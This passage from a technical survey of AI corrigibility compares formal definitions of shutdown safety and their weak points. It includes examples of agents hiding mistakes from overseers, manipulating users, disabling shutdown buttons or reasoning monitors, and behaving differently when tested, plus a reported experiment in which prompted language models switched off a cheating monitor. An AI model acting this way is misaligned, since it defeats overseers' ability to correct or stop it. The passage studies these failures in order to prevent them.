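Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents not to attempt manipulation or deception at all. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown instructability does not guarantee this. It allows an agent to influence the overseer's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, provided the agent does enough good at the same time. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure does 100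 units of good and the manipulation does 30 units of harm, the overseer is 70 units better off and has no need to ask for shutdown.

An agent may also manipulate the overseer into being vigilant, for example by frightening them into asking for shutdown far more often than necessary. This would break Thornley's ban on causing the button to be pressed, but the vigilance condition doesn't limit unnecessary requests. Thorstad drops that ban and also leaves deception out of his version of the shutdown problem.

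A shutdown instructable agent can still withhold information to avoid being shut down. Carey and Everitt disagree. They think the definition excludes the most worrying kinds of influence, and say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. But suppose the warehouse agent from the discussion of obedience now obeys every request, makes mistakes on one day in ten, and still leaves them out of its daily report. A normal day is worth 1, a day with a mistake is worth −5 unless the overseer stops the agent, and stopping it is worth 0. The overseer sees the same report every morning, so letting the agent run is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 on average, which is better than stopping it. The overseer therefore doesn't need to request shutdown, and the agent is shutdown instructable. With honest reports, the overseer would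 have stopped it on the days with mistakes and averaged 0.9.

The definition limits how much harm, on average, an agent can conceal in this way, but it doesn't require the agent to be honest. If each mistake had a value of −20, letting the agent run would be worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and a vigilant overseer would have to stop it every morning, even if it hid its mistakes.

### How model-agnostic is the definition?

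The definition describes the agent only by its policy, so the agent doesn't need a utility function, and its preferences may be complete, incomplete or absent.

Knowing the agent's policy is still a demanding requirement. Carey and Everitt's model contains a single yes-or-no request. They treat a longer interaction as a series of such problems, one for each moment at which the agent could shut down, and count everything the agent did before that moment as its early decisions. Whether the overseer ought to ask at a given moment depends on what the agent would do afterwards, so a tester checking vigilance on Monday may need to know what the agent would do on Friday.

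Vigilance and caution both refer to the overseer's true utility function. Carey and Everitt say this rules out the most direct use of their definition, which would be to build its conditions into the agent as constraints. Designers want a correctable agent largely because they may have misspecified what people value, and a method that needs those values as an input would fail if the specification were wrong.

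Nayebi objects that relying on an explicit human utility baseline limits practical use. His alternative gives the agent five objectives in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do the task. The first four don't mention what the human values. But to prove that people will benefit from this agent, Nayebi assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that caution holds, and both assumptions still refer to human utility.

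This means that Nayebi's version of caution concerns the value of shutdown in the starting state, before the agent has done anything, whereas Carey and Everitt's concerns the results of shutting the agent down after it has acted. The hospital agent would satisfy Nayebi's version, because on its first day the old records system still existed. His design would rely on the objective of avoiding irreversible effects to prevent the deletion.

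However, a definition can refer to human values without requiring the agent to know them. The agent might satisfy vigilance just by explaining its plans well. A tester doesn't need to know the whole utility function either. To test vigilance, they only have to judge whether letting the agent continue would be worse than shutting it down. To test caution, they only have to judge whether shutdown would leave the overseer below neutral. In many cases people would agree on both, as they would about the hospital. The dependence on values matters most when people disagree about whether an agent is doing harm, or can't tell.

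Carey and Everitt state that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and a particular interaction. Suppose an agent prints a long technical log before each step. An engineer reads it and stops the agent when something is wrong. A new employee doesn't understand the log and never stops the agent. The same policy ensures vigilance with the engineer but not with the new employee. A developer who tests an agent with expert staff therefore can't assume that the result will hold for customers.

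An agent can also fail to be shutdown instructable through no fault of its own. If an honest chatbot's user dislikes the conversation but is too distracted to ask it to stop, the user isn't vigilant and the chatbot isn't shutdown instructable. That seems right if the aim is to guarantee people's safety, since distraction can be as dangerous as deception. It works less well for grading agents. A developer might prefer to ask whether the agent made vigilance reasonably easy, but that standard would no longer support the proof of benefit.

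**Probability 1.** Obedience and vigilance must both hold with certainty. The theorem on non-obstruction explains why, since for any lapse, however rare, some overseer would find it unbearable. That argument depends on allowing losses of any size. If losses have a limit, some failures are tolerable. Nayebi proves a result of this kind for a single round of interaction. A failure in his model means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies, or does something irreversible. Let B be the largest possible loss and g the average benefit when no failure occurs. His bound implies that the human still benefits on average as long as the probability of failure is at most

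g / (B + g)

If g is 1 and B is 99, the highest acceptable failure rate is 1 percent. If B rises to 999,999, it is one in a million. Approximate guarantees may therefore be good enough for a customer service agent, whose mistakes do little harm. For an agent that could cause a catastrophe, the acceptable failure rate could be too low to verify by testing.

### Approximating vigilance and caution

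Carey and Everitt reply to worries about values by pointing to existing methods for achieving something close to vigilance and caution without full knowledge of what people want. They think the formal definition is useful partly because it gives these methods an exact target. They expect some of the methods to fall short of that target, and they leave the question of when a method comes close enough to be safe to future work.

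For vigilance, they suggest having AI advisors debate the merits of an agent's plan in front of the overseer, or training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail. Indifference methods could remove some of the agent's incentive to lie, and researchers could look for lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Researchers can use evidence about the agent's internals under a behavioral definition, but that evidence has to support a conclusion about what the overseer will do. Even a detector that caught every lie would not ensure vigilance if the overseer ignored its warnings, or if the agent misled the overseer with true statements.

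Carey and Everitt suggest making an agent cautious through penalties that steer it towards actions with small or reversible effects. One such method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals. Designers can choose these goals without knowing exactly what the overseer values. An agent trained this way would have a reason not to delete the hospital's old records system.

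These penalties don't match caution exactly, though. An effect might be reversible only while the agent is running. If the agent encrypts the old records and keeps the key, nobody can restore them once it has shut down. An agent might also become indispensable without any single action having a large effect. If the hospital's staff forget how to manage without it, shutdown becomes more harmful every month.

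Another approach treats obedience separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that makes an agent accept shutdown and other changes to its goals. Roughly, the agent scores each action as if it were going to refuse any such change, and gets a small bonus for accepting. It then has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent a request, and a slight reason to comply with one. Hudson says this handles shutting down on request, and that designers can address vigilance and caution through the original goal.

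That does not change the part that depends on human values. Suppose the chatbot's original goal is to hold people's attention. After conversion, it would stop when asked and would gain nothing merely from preventing the request. But if charm also makes users more attentive while they stay, the chatbot still has a reason to be charming, and users who would be better off leaving may still never ask it to stop.

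## Leaving the shutdown mechanism alone: bans on influence and invariance tests

The charming chatbot keeps running because its charm makes people less likely to ask it to stop. An obvious remedy is to forbid such influence. The simplest rule would be that an agent must never change the probability of shutdown.

### Why an absolute ban fails

A ban on changing a probability needs a starting value. In the model behind Thornley's theorems, which Thorstad reproduces, the option of leaving the button alone supplies that value. Real situations rarely have an option that clearly counts as doing so. Suppose an office switches off its coffee robot on 80% of days if the robot is idle, but on only 10% of days if it makes good coffee. The ban forbids the robot from making good coffee if the starting value is 80%, and from running out of beans if it is 10%. Almost anything the robot does affects what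 people think of it, and therefore how likely they are to turn it off.

The rule also treats serving the user well the same as deceiving them. Thornley points out that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids being shut down by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Flattering the user and making them good coffee might lower the probability of shutdown by the same amount, so the change in probability doesn't show which one the agent did. Thornley concludes that what counts as resistance depends partly on what people prefer. A ban on resistance would therefore require knowledge of the overseer's values, which a ban on all influence seemed to avoid.

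Designers could instead list the forbidden actions, such as disabling the switch. Hudson objects that nobody can list every way of preventing a shutdown request, and that an agent may notice ways that people missed. A workable rule has to identify the influence it forbids by some general feature. Neutrality, for example, forbids influence only when the agent has to give something up to exert it. Other rules refer to the overseer's instruction, or to what the agent would do if its switch didn't work.

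### Never blocking and never causing shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use the overseer's instruction. In their model, each of a robot's options is a pair [a, x]. The first part is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it stays on, and the second part is a way of doing its task. The overseer's instruction is a*, which is 1 for "shut down" and 0 otherwise. The robot can keep to the status quo, which follows the instruction. It can also block its shutdown by choosing an option with a = 0, or cause it by choosing one with a = 1. Benavoli and colleagues set three requirements:

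1. When the overseer wants shutdown, blocking is always dominated, meaning that the robot always has a better option.
2. When the overseer doesn't want shutdown, causing it is always dominated.
3. The robot's preferences about its task don't depend on its preferences about shutdown, or the other way round.

The first two requirements are mostly about choices. "Dominated" refers to the robot's utility, but in practice the robot never blocks or causes shutdown against instructions, and an observer can check that without knowing its utility. The third requirement is only about preferences. Benavoli and colleagues include it because they think of the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value shouldn't depend on the robot's current task.

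Benavoli and colleagues prove that the third requirement, with some standard assumptions, makes the robot's utility a sum of one number for shutdown and another for the task. The first two requirements can then hold for every task only if the number for shutdown depends on the instruction. In effect, the robot gets a bonus for obeying. Suppose the best and worst ways of doing a task differ in value by 10. A bonus of 11 is enough, because obeying and doing the task badly (11 + 0) beats disobeying and doing it well (10). But with five such tasks, disobeying could gain the robot 50, so a bonus of 11 would be too small. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so the robot would have no reason to do the task well. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank options as a dictionary ranks words, comparing obedience first and task value only between equally obedient options.

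This rule needs no starting probability. A robot that makes good coffee passes, since a contented overseer doesn't tell it to shut down. Unfortunately, the charming chatbot passes for the same reason. The model treats the instruction as given, so the robot acts only after the overseer has decided, and the first two requirements don't limit how it might affect that decision. Together they require the robot to shut down when told to and stay on otherwise. Requiring it to stay on also rules out a shutdown-aligned agent that realizes it is doing harm and stops without being told.

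Strict priority has a drawback too. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to a café, because any drive carries a small risk of a fatal accident. They think a rule about shutdown is more practical, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a qualified pilot ready when the autopilot turns off. But the problem returns if strict priority applies to the probability of obeying and the robot can affect how reliable its own switch is. A robot that could raise the switch's reliability from 99.99 to 99.999 percent would have to do so before it did any work, and then look for the next improvement.

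### Acting as if requests had no effect

An invariance rule requires the agent to act as it would if shutdown requests had no effect. A robot that makes good coffee to please people follows the rule, since it would make the same coffee even if its off switch were broken. A robot that hides the remote control only when the remote works breaks the rule because it is responding to the prospect of shutdown.

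Hudson formalizes this idea in a paper revised in August 2026 and illustrates it with a gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles. An agent's goal is to reach a target tile. On the way it must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables that tile. If the agent can refuse requests, it does best by walking straight to the target and refusing. If the designers remove its ability to refuse, it does better to detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it may walk back and forth over the tile until a request arrives. The designers want an agent that walks straight to the target and stops if asked.

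In Hudson's definition, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions never depend on whether requests through designated channels take effect. In symbols, slightly simplified:

A*(s, P) = A*(s, P_C) for every state s and every set of states C

P gives the probabilities of what happens after each action. P_C is the same, except that in the states in C a designated request leaves the agent running with its old goal. A*(s, P) is the set of optimal actions for the goal in state s. The definition covers requests to change the agent's goal, including requests to shut down, which Hudson treats as one kind of change.

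Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 2 from that, and the tile triggers a request half the time. The table shows each action's value before and after Hudson's transformation, which scores every action as if the agent refused requests and adds a bonus, δ, for accepting them.

| Action | Original goal, requests take effect | Original goal, requests have no effect | Transformed goal |
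|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button, refuse requests | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 8 | 8 | 8 + δ |

Under the original goal, refusing is the only best action when requests take effect, but accepting is just as good when they don't. The set of best actions changes, so the goal isn't corrigible. It also fails if the agent can't refuse, because pressing the button is then best when requests take effect and going straight is best when they don't.

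The agent receives the transformed reward as soon as it chooses an action, and it doesn't look further ahead. Its best action is to go straight and accept, whether or not requests take effect. Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any goal that places no value on the agent's own goals. If the world responds only to the agent's actions and not to its goal, the agent also achieves its original goal as well as before, up to the first request.

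The agent accepts shutdown because of the bonus, which the definition doesn't require. Without it, the agent would be indifferent between accepting and refusing in both cases, and its goal would still count as corrigible. The goal would also count as corrigible if the agent received δ for *refusing*. The definition also doesn't rule out influence that has no downside for the agent. If pressing the button had no downside, the transformed agent might press it, so Hudson advises ensuring that disrupting the channels has at least a slight one.

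The definition is deliberately restricted to designated channels. An earlier post about the same work, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, first considers an agent that is indifferent to every kind of shutdown, but rejects this definition because an attacker could exploit such an agent and it might behave recklessly. The post suggests that the designated signals could include several buttons, a spoken code phrase and a time limit. The agent may still try to avoid shutdown from any other source. If a developer forgot to designate the power supply, for example, an agent that guarded its plug could still satisfy the definition.

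### Hudson's experiments

Hudson's first experiment uses a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, one designated and one not. Each tile sends a shutdown request 90 percent of the time and has its own disabling button. The agent should disable only the undesignated tile and accept requests from the designated one. Hudson trained small neural networks in five ways, with 64 runs for each: ordinary training, a small reward for accepting shutdown, a large reward for the same, no ability to refuse designated requests, and the corrigibility transformation.

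With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown in 89 percent of runs, nearly every time they received a request. No other method reached 10 percent. The agents that couldn't refuse requests pressed the button to disable the designated tile in 62.5 percent of runs, and in 80 percent when the other tile was already off. This supports Hudson's argument that blocking one form of resistance encourages another.

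The comparison with rewards is less convincing. The large reward for accepting shutdown was 128, four times the reward for reaching the target, so accepting should have been the better choice. Yet agents trained with it accepted in only 9 percent of runs. Before the main training, Hudson had trained all the agents on routes in which they refused requests, so the result may partly reflect how quickly each method overcame that early training.

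In the second experiment, an agent collects fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that would make it collect only ripe fruit. The agent should pick fruit whether or not it is supervised, and accept the update. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted an update in 98 percent of test runs, against 5 percent for ordinarily trained agents. Agents that couldn't refuse updates mostly avoided supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces per run while ordinary agents picked 7.8. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation here, but where fruit was scarce it led to updates in 74 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent with the transformation.

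Hudson also measured how much each agent's choices differed from those of an agent trained without any updates, which is close to a direct test of invariance. The transformed agents differed least. The agents with a large reward differed more, mainly when they stood next to a ripe fruit, which they often ignored to look for a supervised one.

The third experiment tested the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo on 64 coding problems from ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass the tests only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The prompt told the models to cheat, but also said that a monitor would read their reasoning and that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected the intention to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 percent of the time on average, ranging from 33 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 100 percent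 for GLM-5-Turbo. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced the average to 1 percent. The rate of attempts to disguise their reasoning, nearly all of them by Kimi-K2.5, fell from 17 percent to 0.1 percent.

These figures are weak evidence about whether the models had acquired a corrigible goal. The new prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so ordinary instruction-following could explain most of the first drop. The second drop could have occurred because the new prompt, unlike the original ones, didn't make avoiding detection part of the goal. The prompt also didn't mention shutdown, only that the code would not run. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to have a more robust effect than prompting, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

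### From goals to policies

Hudson defines a property of goals by the actions that would be optimal for them, but a trained agent may not act optimally and may have no single goal. A reader of the post objected that trained models don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them. The reply was that the transformed reward still reinforces corrigible behavior, and that this behavior is what matters. A behavioral definition would apply to that behavior directly.

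The following version is this reference's own restatement, not Hudson's. Run one policy π in two matched environments that differ only in whether designated shutdown requests take effect, and give the agent reliable information about which one it is in. The policy is invariant if

π(a | h, on) = π(a | h, off)

for every action a and every history h before a request takes effect. "On" and "off" stand for the information that requests do or don't take effect.

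The test only works if the agent can tell the two environments apart. Otherwise, any policy would act the same in both, and even a robot that always pressed the button would pass. Hudson's definition avoids this by working out the best actions separately for each environment.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) sets up a similar comparison for supervision. The agent can take a shortcut across a tile, but it loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see when. It should take the long way round in either case. Leike and colleagues suggest penalizing an agent according to how much its actions reveal about whether the supervisor is present. The same quantity could measure how far a policy is from invariance, with zero for a policy that passes.

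The two-environment test applies to policies and Hudson's definition applies to goals, so an agent can pass the test even though its original goal fails the definition. For example, an agent that learned to press the button when its switch worked might go on pressing it out of habit after being told that the switch was broken. Hudson's definition also covers every state and every set of states in which requests might fail, while a tester can try only a few. Hudson's proofs are about optimal actions, so they don't show that a particular trained policy will pass. The test is stricter than the definition in one respect, because it requires the agent to choose between equally good actions with the same frequencies in both environments, while the definition lets those frequencies differ.

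In return, a tester needs neither the agent's goal nor the overseer's utility function.

### Safe interruptibility

An older form of invariance concerns what an agent learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, an unintended effect of the shutdowns.

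Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's own "base" policy with one imposed by its operators. The agent is safely interruptible if its base policy approaches what would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again. The operators must at first let some interruptions fail at random so that the agent can explore, but the probability that an interruption works rises towards 1.

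Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard methods for estimating the value of each action. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates for the actions that led to them. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the best policy is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 if they succeed at least half the time. Avoiding the place where interruptions happen is worth 1.8, so an agent that learns from its interrupted behavior will avoid it. Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, and Sarsa becomes so if its updates use an action drawn from the base policy. Leike and colleagues say that policy gradient methods, which are commonly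 used to train language models, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change can sometimes fix this.

Safe interruptibility resembles invariance because the agent ends up acting as if it would not be interrupted. But it constrains only the policy the agent learns in the long run, not its policy at any particular time. Two agents could behave identically today while only one was learning to avoid its operators. Safe interruptibility also assumes that interruptions work. Gunter and colleagues observe that this approach has no shutdown state and instead forces the agent to take a chosen action. Hudson criticizes it for leaving the agent and the shutdown signals out of the agent's model of the world. An agent that understood that it ran on a computer and that a signal could stop it would not fit this framework.

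### What invariance lets through and what it rules out

A gridworld agent that walks straight to the target and ignores every request passes the two-environment test, because it does the same whether or not requests would take effect for an agent that accepted them. Invariance therefore can't replace obedience. Requiring obedience as well excludes this agent, but it doesn't exclude a chatbot that charms people to hold their attention and stops when asked. That chatbot is both obedient and invariant if it would be just as charming with users who had no way to stop it. A chatbot that was charming only when users could stop it would fail the invariance test. The test detects manipulation aimed at avoiding shutdown, but permits the same manipulation for another purpose. Hudson accepts a related limit, that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of something else.

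The test can also fail an agent for preparing to be shut down. Orseau and Armstrong discuss a robot interrupted at 2 a.m. every night. They would want it to prepare so that the interruption does little damage to its work. A robot that saves its files at 1:55 only because it expects to stop isn't invariant, even though saving them makes the shutdown less harmful. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. A tester could exempt agreed preparations, but someone would have to decide which ones to allow.

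Agents that can tell the two environments apart pose a harder problem. The test requires them to know whether shutdown requests take effect, but an agent that can use this information may also realize it is being tested. Leike and colleagues mention diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. A shutdown-avoiding agent could do the same, behaving identically in both test environments and disabling its switch only in deployment. For this kind of reason, Biyani and colleagues assessed how recognizable their own shutdown tests were. An agent that suspects the "broken" switch really works could also pass while resisting shutdown, because it may press the disabling button in both environments.

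## Neutrality: never paying costs to change the chance of shutdown

An agent that wants to stay on usually has to spend something to do so, such as the time to disable a switch or the money to bribe a guard. Thornley's neutrality condition rules out that spending. Roughly, a neutral agent never pays a cost to make one lifespan more likely and another less likely. Its work may still affect when people turn it off, since good work pleases them, but it won't do worse work to last longer.

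An invariance test depends on the agent knowing whether shutdown requests take effect. A neutrality test compares the agent's choices with one another, so testers don't have to convince the agent that its off switch is broken.

### Trajectories and lotteries

As before, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley writes a trajectory as a list of what the agent achieves at each timestep, ending in shutdown. For an agent that makes paperclips, ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ means that it makes five paperclips, then four, then shuts down. Shutdown doesn't count towards the length, so this trajectory has length 2.

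Agents rarely know how long they will run, so in practice they choose between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give positive probability to the same set of trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities are very different. Suppose resisting shutdown gives an agent a 1 percent chance of stopping at the first timestep and a 99 percent chance of stopping at the second, and allowing shutdown reverses those figures. The two options are same-length lotteries, because both lengths are possible either way.

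This matters because an agent that chooses at random between lives of different lengths might also choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley replies that a competent agent only ever chooses between same-length lotteries, because it never gives any length a probability of zero. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero and updated its beliefs in the standard way could never raise that probability, whatever the evidence. It might also accept a bet that would lose it everything if its life had that length and win it nothing otherwise.

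### The definition and the paperclip case

Neutrality says that, for any lotteries X and Y, if

1. X and Y are same-length lotteries,
2. for some length with positive probability, the agent prefers X to Y given that length, and
3. for every length with positive probability, the agent weakly prefers X to Y given that length,

then the agent reliably chooses X over Y.

"Given that length" means supposing that the agent's life has that length. To weakly prefer X to Y is to prefer X or to be exactly indifferent between them. The conditions require each length to have a nonzero probability, but the size of that probability doesn't matter.

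Thornley's main example is an agent that has come to value only paperclips and realizes that people want to shut it down. Resisting would use up resources worth one paperclip at the first timestep but make a second timestep much more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a life of length 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in that life | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a life of length 2 | 10% | 90% |
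| Paperclips in that life | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist, because resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But allowing shutdown yields more paperclips at each length, 1 instead of 0 in the short life and 3 instead of 2 in the long one. Resisting is better only in making the long life more likely, and a neutral agent won't give up a paperclip for that. It therefore allows shutdown, even though its goal is as misaligned as before.

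### Where neutrality might come from

Thornley's proposed route to neutrality relies on two premises that are not part of the definition. The first is that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Developers would train it to have preferences only between same-length *trajectories*, and three further assumptions about competent agents extend this to lotteries. One is that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. If the two lotteries share no lengths, the trained agent has no such preference between outcomes, so it prefers neither lottery.

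Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder, because comparing them outcome by outcome can produce circular preferences, which the other two assumptions rule out. Suppose a money-making agent can choose between $3 for certain in a life of length 1 and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $2 in a life of length 1 and a one-third chance of $5 in a life of length 2. An agent comparing outcome by outcome would prefer the certain $3, because $3 is better than $2 and the agent has no preference in the remaining third of cases. But Thornley constructs a chain of six comparisons like this one that ends where it began, so an agent that reasoned this way each time would have circular preferences.

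The second premise is that an agent won't pay to shift probability between options when it has no preference among them. Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream shop that picks each customer's flavor by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavors, you won't pay the seller to bias the wheel. If you let the wheel decide on Mondays, when you could choose a flavor yourself, it would be strange to pay to bias it on Tuesdays, when you couldn't. Ordinary training should also discourage such payments. A coffee-fetching robot that paid a barista to hand it the left of two identical cups would be wasting its user's money.

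Together, the premises imply neutrality. Shifting probability between lengths means shifting it between options that the agent doesn't rank, so the agent won't give up anything to do it. But the ice cream case is persuasive partly because the flavor matters so little. The second premise also has to hold between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with a million, where intuitions about ice cream offer less support. Training might still produce the behavior. In experiments by Cullen and colleagues, training agents to choose at random between lengths made them less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down.

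An agent could be neutral for other reasons. Suppose it had complete preferences but was wrongly certain that nothing it did could affect when it shut down. It would see no point in giving anything up to resist, so it would choose as a neutral agent does. Thornley prefers not to rely on a false belief, because a capable agent might discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to protect the false one. But this agent and one with incomplete preferences would both pass a test of neutrality, as they should under a behavioral definition.

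### When neutrality rules out resistance

Neutrality is defined for pairs of options, but an agent usually has more than two. Thornley therefore adds a condition called Maximality. The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available option, and it chooses at random among the remaining options.

The other condition that the theorem needs is called "Resisting Shutdown is Costly". It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, R, there is an available way of allowing shutdown, A, such that

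1. A and R are same-length lotteries,
2. for some length with positive probability, the agent prefers A to R given that length, and
3. for every length with positive probability, the agent weakly prefers A to R given that length.

According to the theorem, an agent that satisfies Neutrality and Maximality never resists shutdown when resisting is costly in this sense. To prove this, let R be any way of resisting and A the matching way of allowing shutdown. By Neutrality, the agent would reliably choose A over R, so it prefers A. By Maximality, it never chooses R while A is available, whatever other options it has. Under a parallel condition, a similar proof shows that the agent won't incur costs to bring about its own shutdown either.

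The proof is short because the three parts of the costliness condition are the same as the three conditions in Neutrality. Most of the argument therefore depends on how often resisting is costly. Thornley thinks it almost always is, because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could nearly always have spent on something it values. If it did that instead of resisting, it would do better at some length and no worse at any other.

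### Resistance that costs the agent nothing

Thornley discusses an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent already puts all its resources into paperclips, so building the factory elsewhere would leave it with fewer paperclips. If building there counts as resistance, the resistance isn't costly, and the theorem doesn't apply. Thornley replies that the resistance is accidental, since the agent would have left the button alone if it had been anywhere else. Developers can provide several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

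That remedy works less well if the shutdown mechanism hinders the agent's work. Suppose a monitoring program can halt the agent but also slows its computer, so that deleting the program would yield more paperclips at every length. Neutrality would then *require* the agent to delete the program rather than leave it alone. Moving the program to another machine helps only if the program then no longer slows the agent down. Adding more monitors could make the problem worse, because the agent would gain by removing each one.

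A neutral agent might build other agents to help it, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley points out that the easiest way to make a new agent is to copy the existing one, and a perfect copy would also be neutral. Removing the neutrality while keeping the abilities would probably require further training, and the original agent would then have its own problem of getting the new agents to do what it wants. People could also watch for the creation of new agents more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

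These are reasons to think the problem is manageable, but they don't follow from neutrality. An agent may not have to train a successor if it can hire an existing system with different preferences, and an ordinary program that restarts a server needs no preferences. Hudson addresses the problem directly by penalizing any action that creates an agent that won't accept correction or that would create other such agents. But the proof assumes that the designers already know which actions those are.

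Resistance can also be worthwhile at a given length because of what the agent would learn by surviving. In another of Thornley's cases, allowing shutdown has the same results as before, but if the agent resisted and survived, it would take that as evidence of its own power and expect to make ten paperclips at the second timestep.

| | Allow | Resist with many resources | Resist with few resources |
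|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a life of length 1 | 90% | 10% | 89.99% |
| Paperclips in that life | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a life of length 2 | 10% | 90% | 10.01% |
| Paperclips in that life | 3 | 10 | 11 |

If the agent has only the first two options, allowing shutdown is better in the short life and resisting is better in the long one. Neutrality doesn't determine which one it chooses, so a neutral agent may resist.

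Thornley replies that if the agent allows shutdown and people leave it running, that is good news too, because it suggests that they will let the agent pursue its goals. Thornley expects this news to matter more, since agents will probably be less certain about what people will do than about their own power. Thornley also argues that as an agent becomes surer of both, it will learn less about either from surviving, but resisting will still use up resources.

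Another reply, shown in the last column of the table, is that neutrality requires the agent to choose a feeble attempt to resist over a serious one. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would then expect 11 paperclips instead of 10. But the feeble attempt raises its chance of surviving by only one hundredth of a percentage point compared with allowing shutdown. This reply assumes that the agent always has a weaker attempt available that will nearly always fail, which is false if its only way to resist is a single command that might well work.

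Developers can also make resisting shutdown less attractive to agents. For example, they could pledge not to trade with agents that resist, or train agents to have even a weak aversion to resisting.

Secrecy raises a similar problem. Suppose the paperclip agent could build a second factory openly, or secretly at a slightly higher cost. Building it openly is better in a short life, but secrecy could be better in a long one, because people who know about the factory may try to close it. A neutral agent might therefore choose secrecy. Thornley's point about good news helps to some extent, since people who see the factory going up and leave the agent running probably don't object to the factory. But they might instead be slow to respond, or might try to close the factory without shutting the agent down.

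### Neutrality+ and long-term investment

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent that manages a user's money can either take $1 now or invest and receive $3 at the next timestep. Either way, it has a 1 percent chance of shutting down before that timestep. Taking the dollar earns $1 more than investing if the agent shuts down, and investing earns $2 more if it doesn't. Neutrality permits either choice, but a useful agent should invest.

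Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For same-length lotteries X and Y with a finite number of possible lengths, the agent reliably chooses X over Y if

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ)

Xᵢ is lottery X given length i, uᵢ(Xᵢ) is its expected utility for the agent, and each sum runs over all possible lengths. If a dollar counts equally at every length, taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but Neutrality+ omits the probabilities.

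The sum only makes sense if value is measured on the same scale at every length. Thornley would set the scale by training the agent to be exactly indifferent between two coin tosses. Each toss gives the agent an even chance of a short or a long life, but one adds a dollar only if the life is short, and the other only if it is long. An agent that is indifferent between them values an extra dollar equally at both lengths. The proof also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility among lotteries of any single length, and that its preferences meet some further consistency conditions.

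Developers can give different lengths different weights. To make the agent treat short lives as half as likely as long ones, they can train it to value an extra dollar in a short life as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one. The agent then behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect the chances of different lengths. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for the future, as long as the chance of an early death was small, but wouldn't try to postpone death.

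However, Neutrality+ makes the evidence-of-power case worse. If a paperclip counts equally at each length, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting with many resources scores 0 + 10 = 10. With these weights, Neutrality+ requires the agent to resist, whereas Neutrality only permitted it to.

### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay taxes because either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will be richer if you don't pay. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. In the same way, Thorstad says, a neutral agent does its best for each possible lifespan and ignores that its actions can affect which one it gets.

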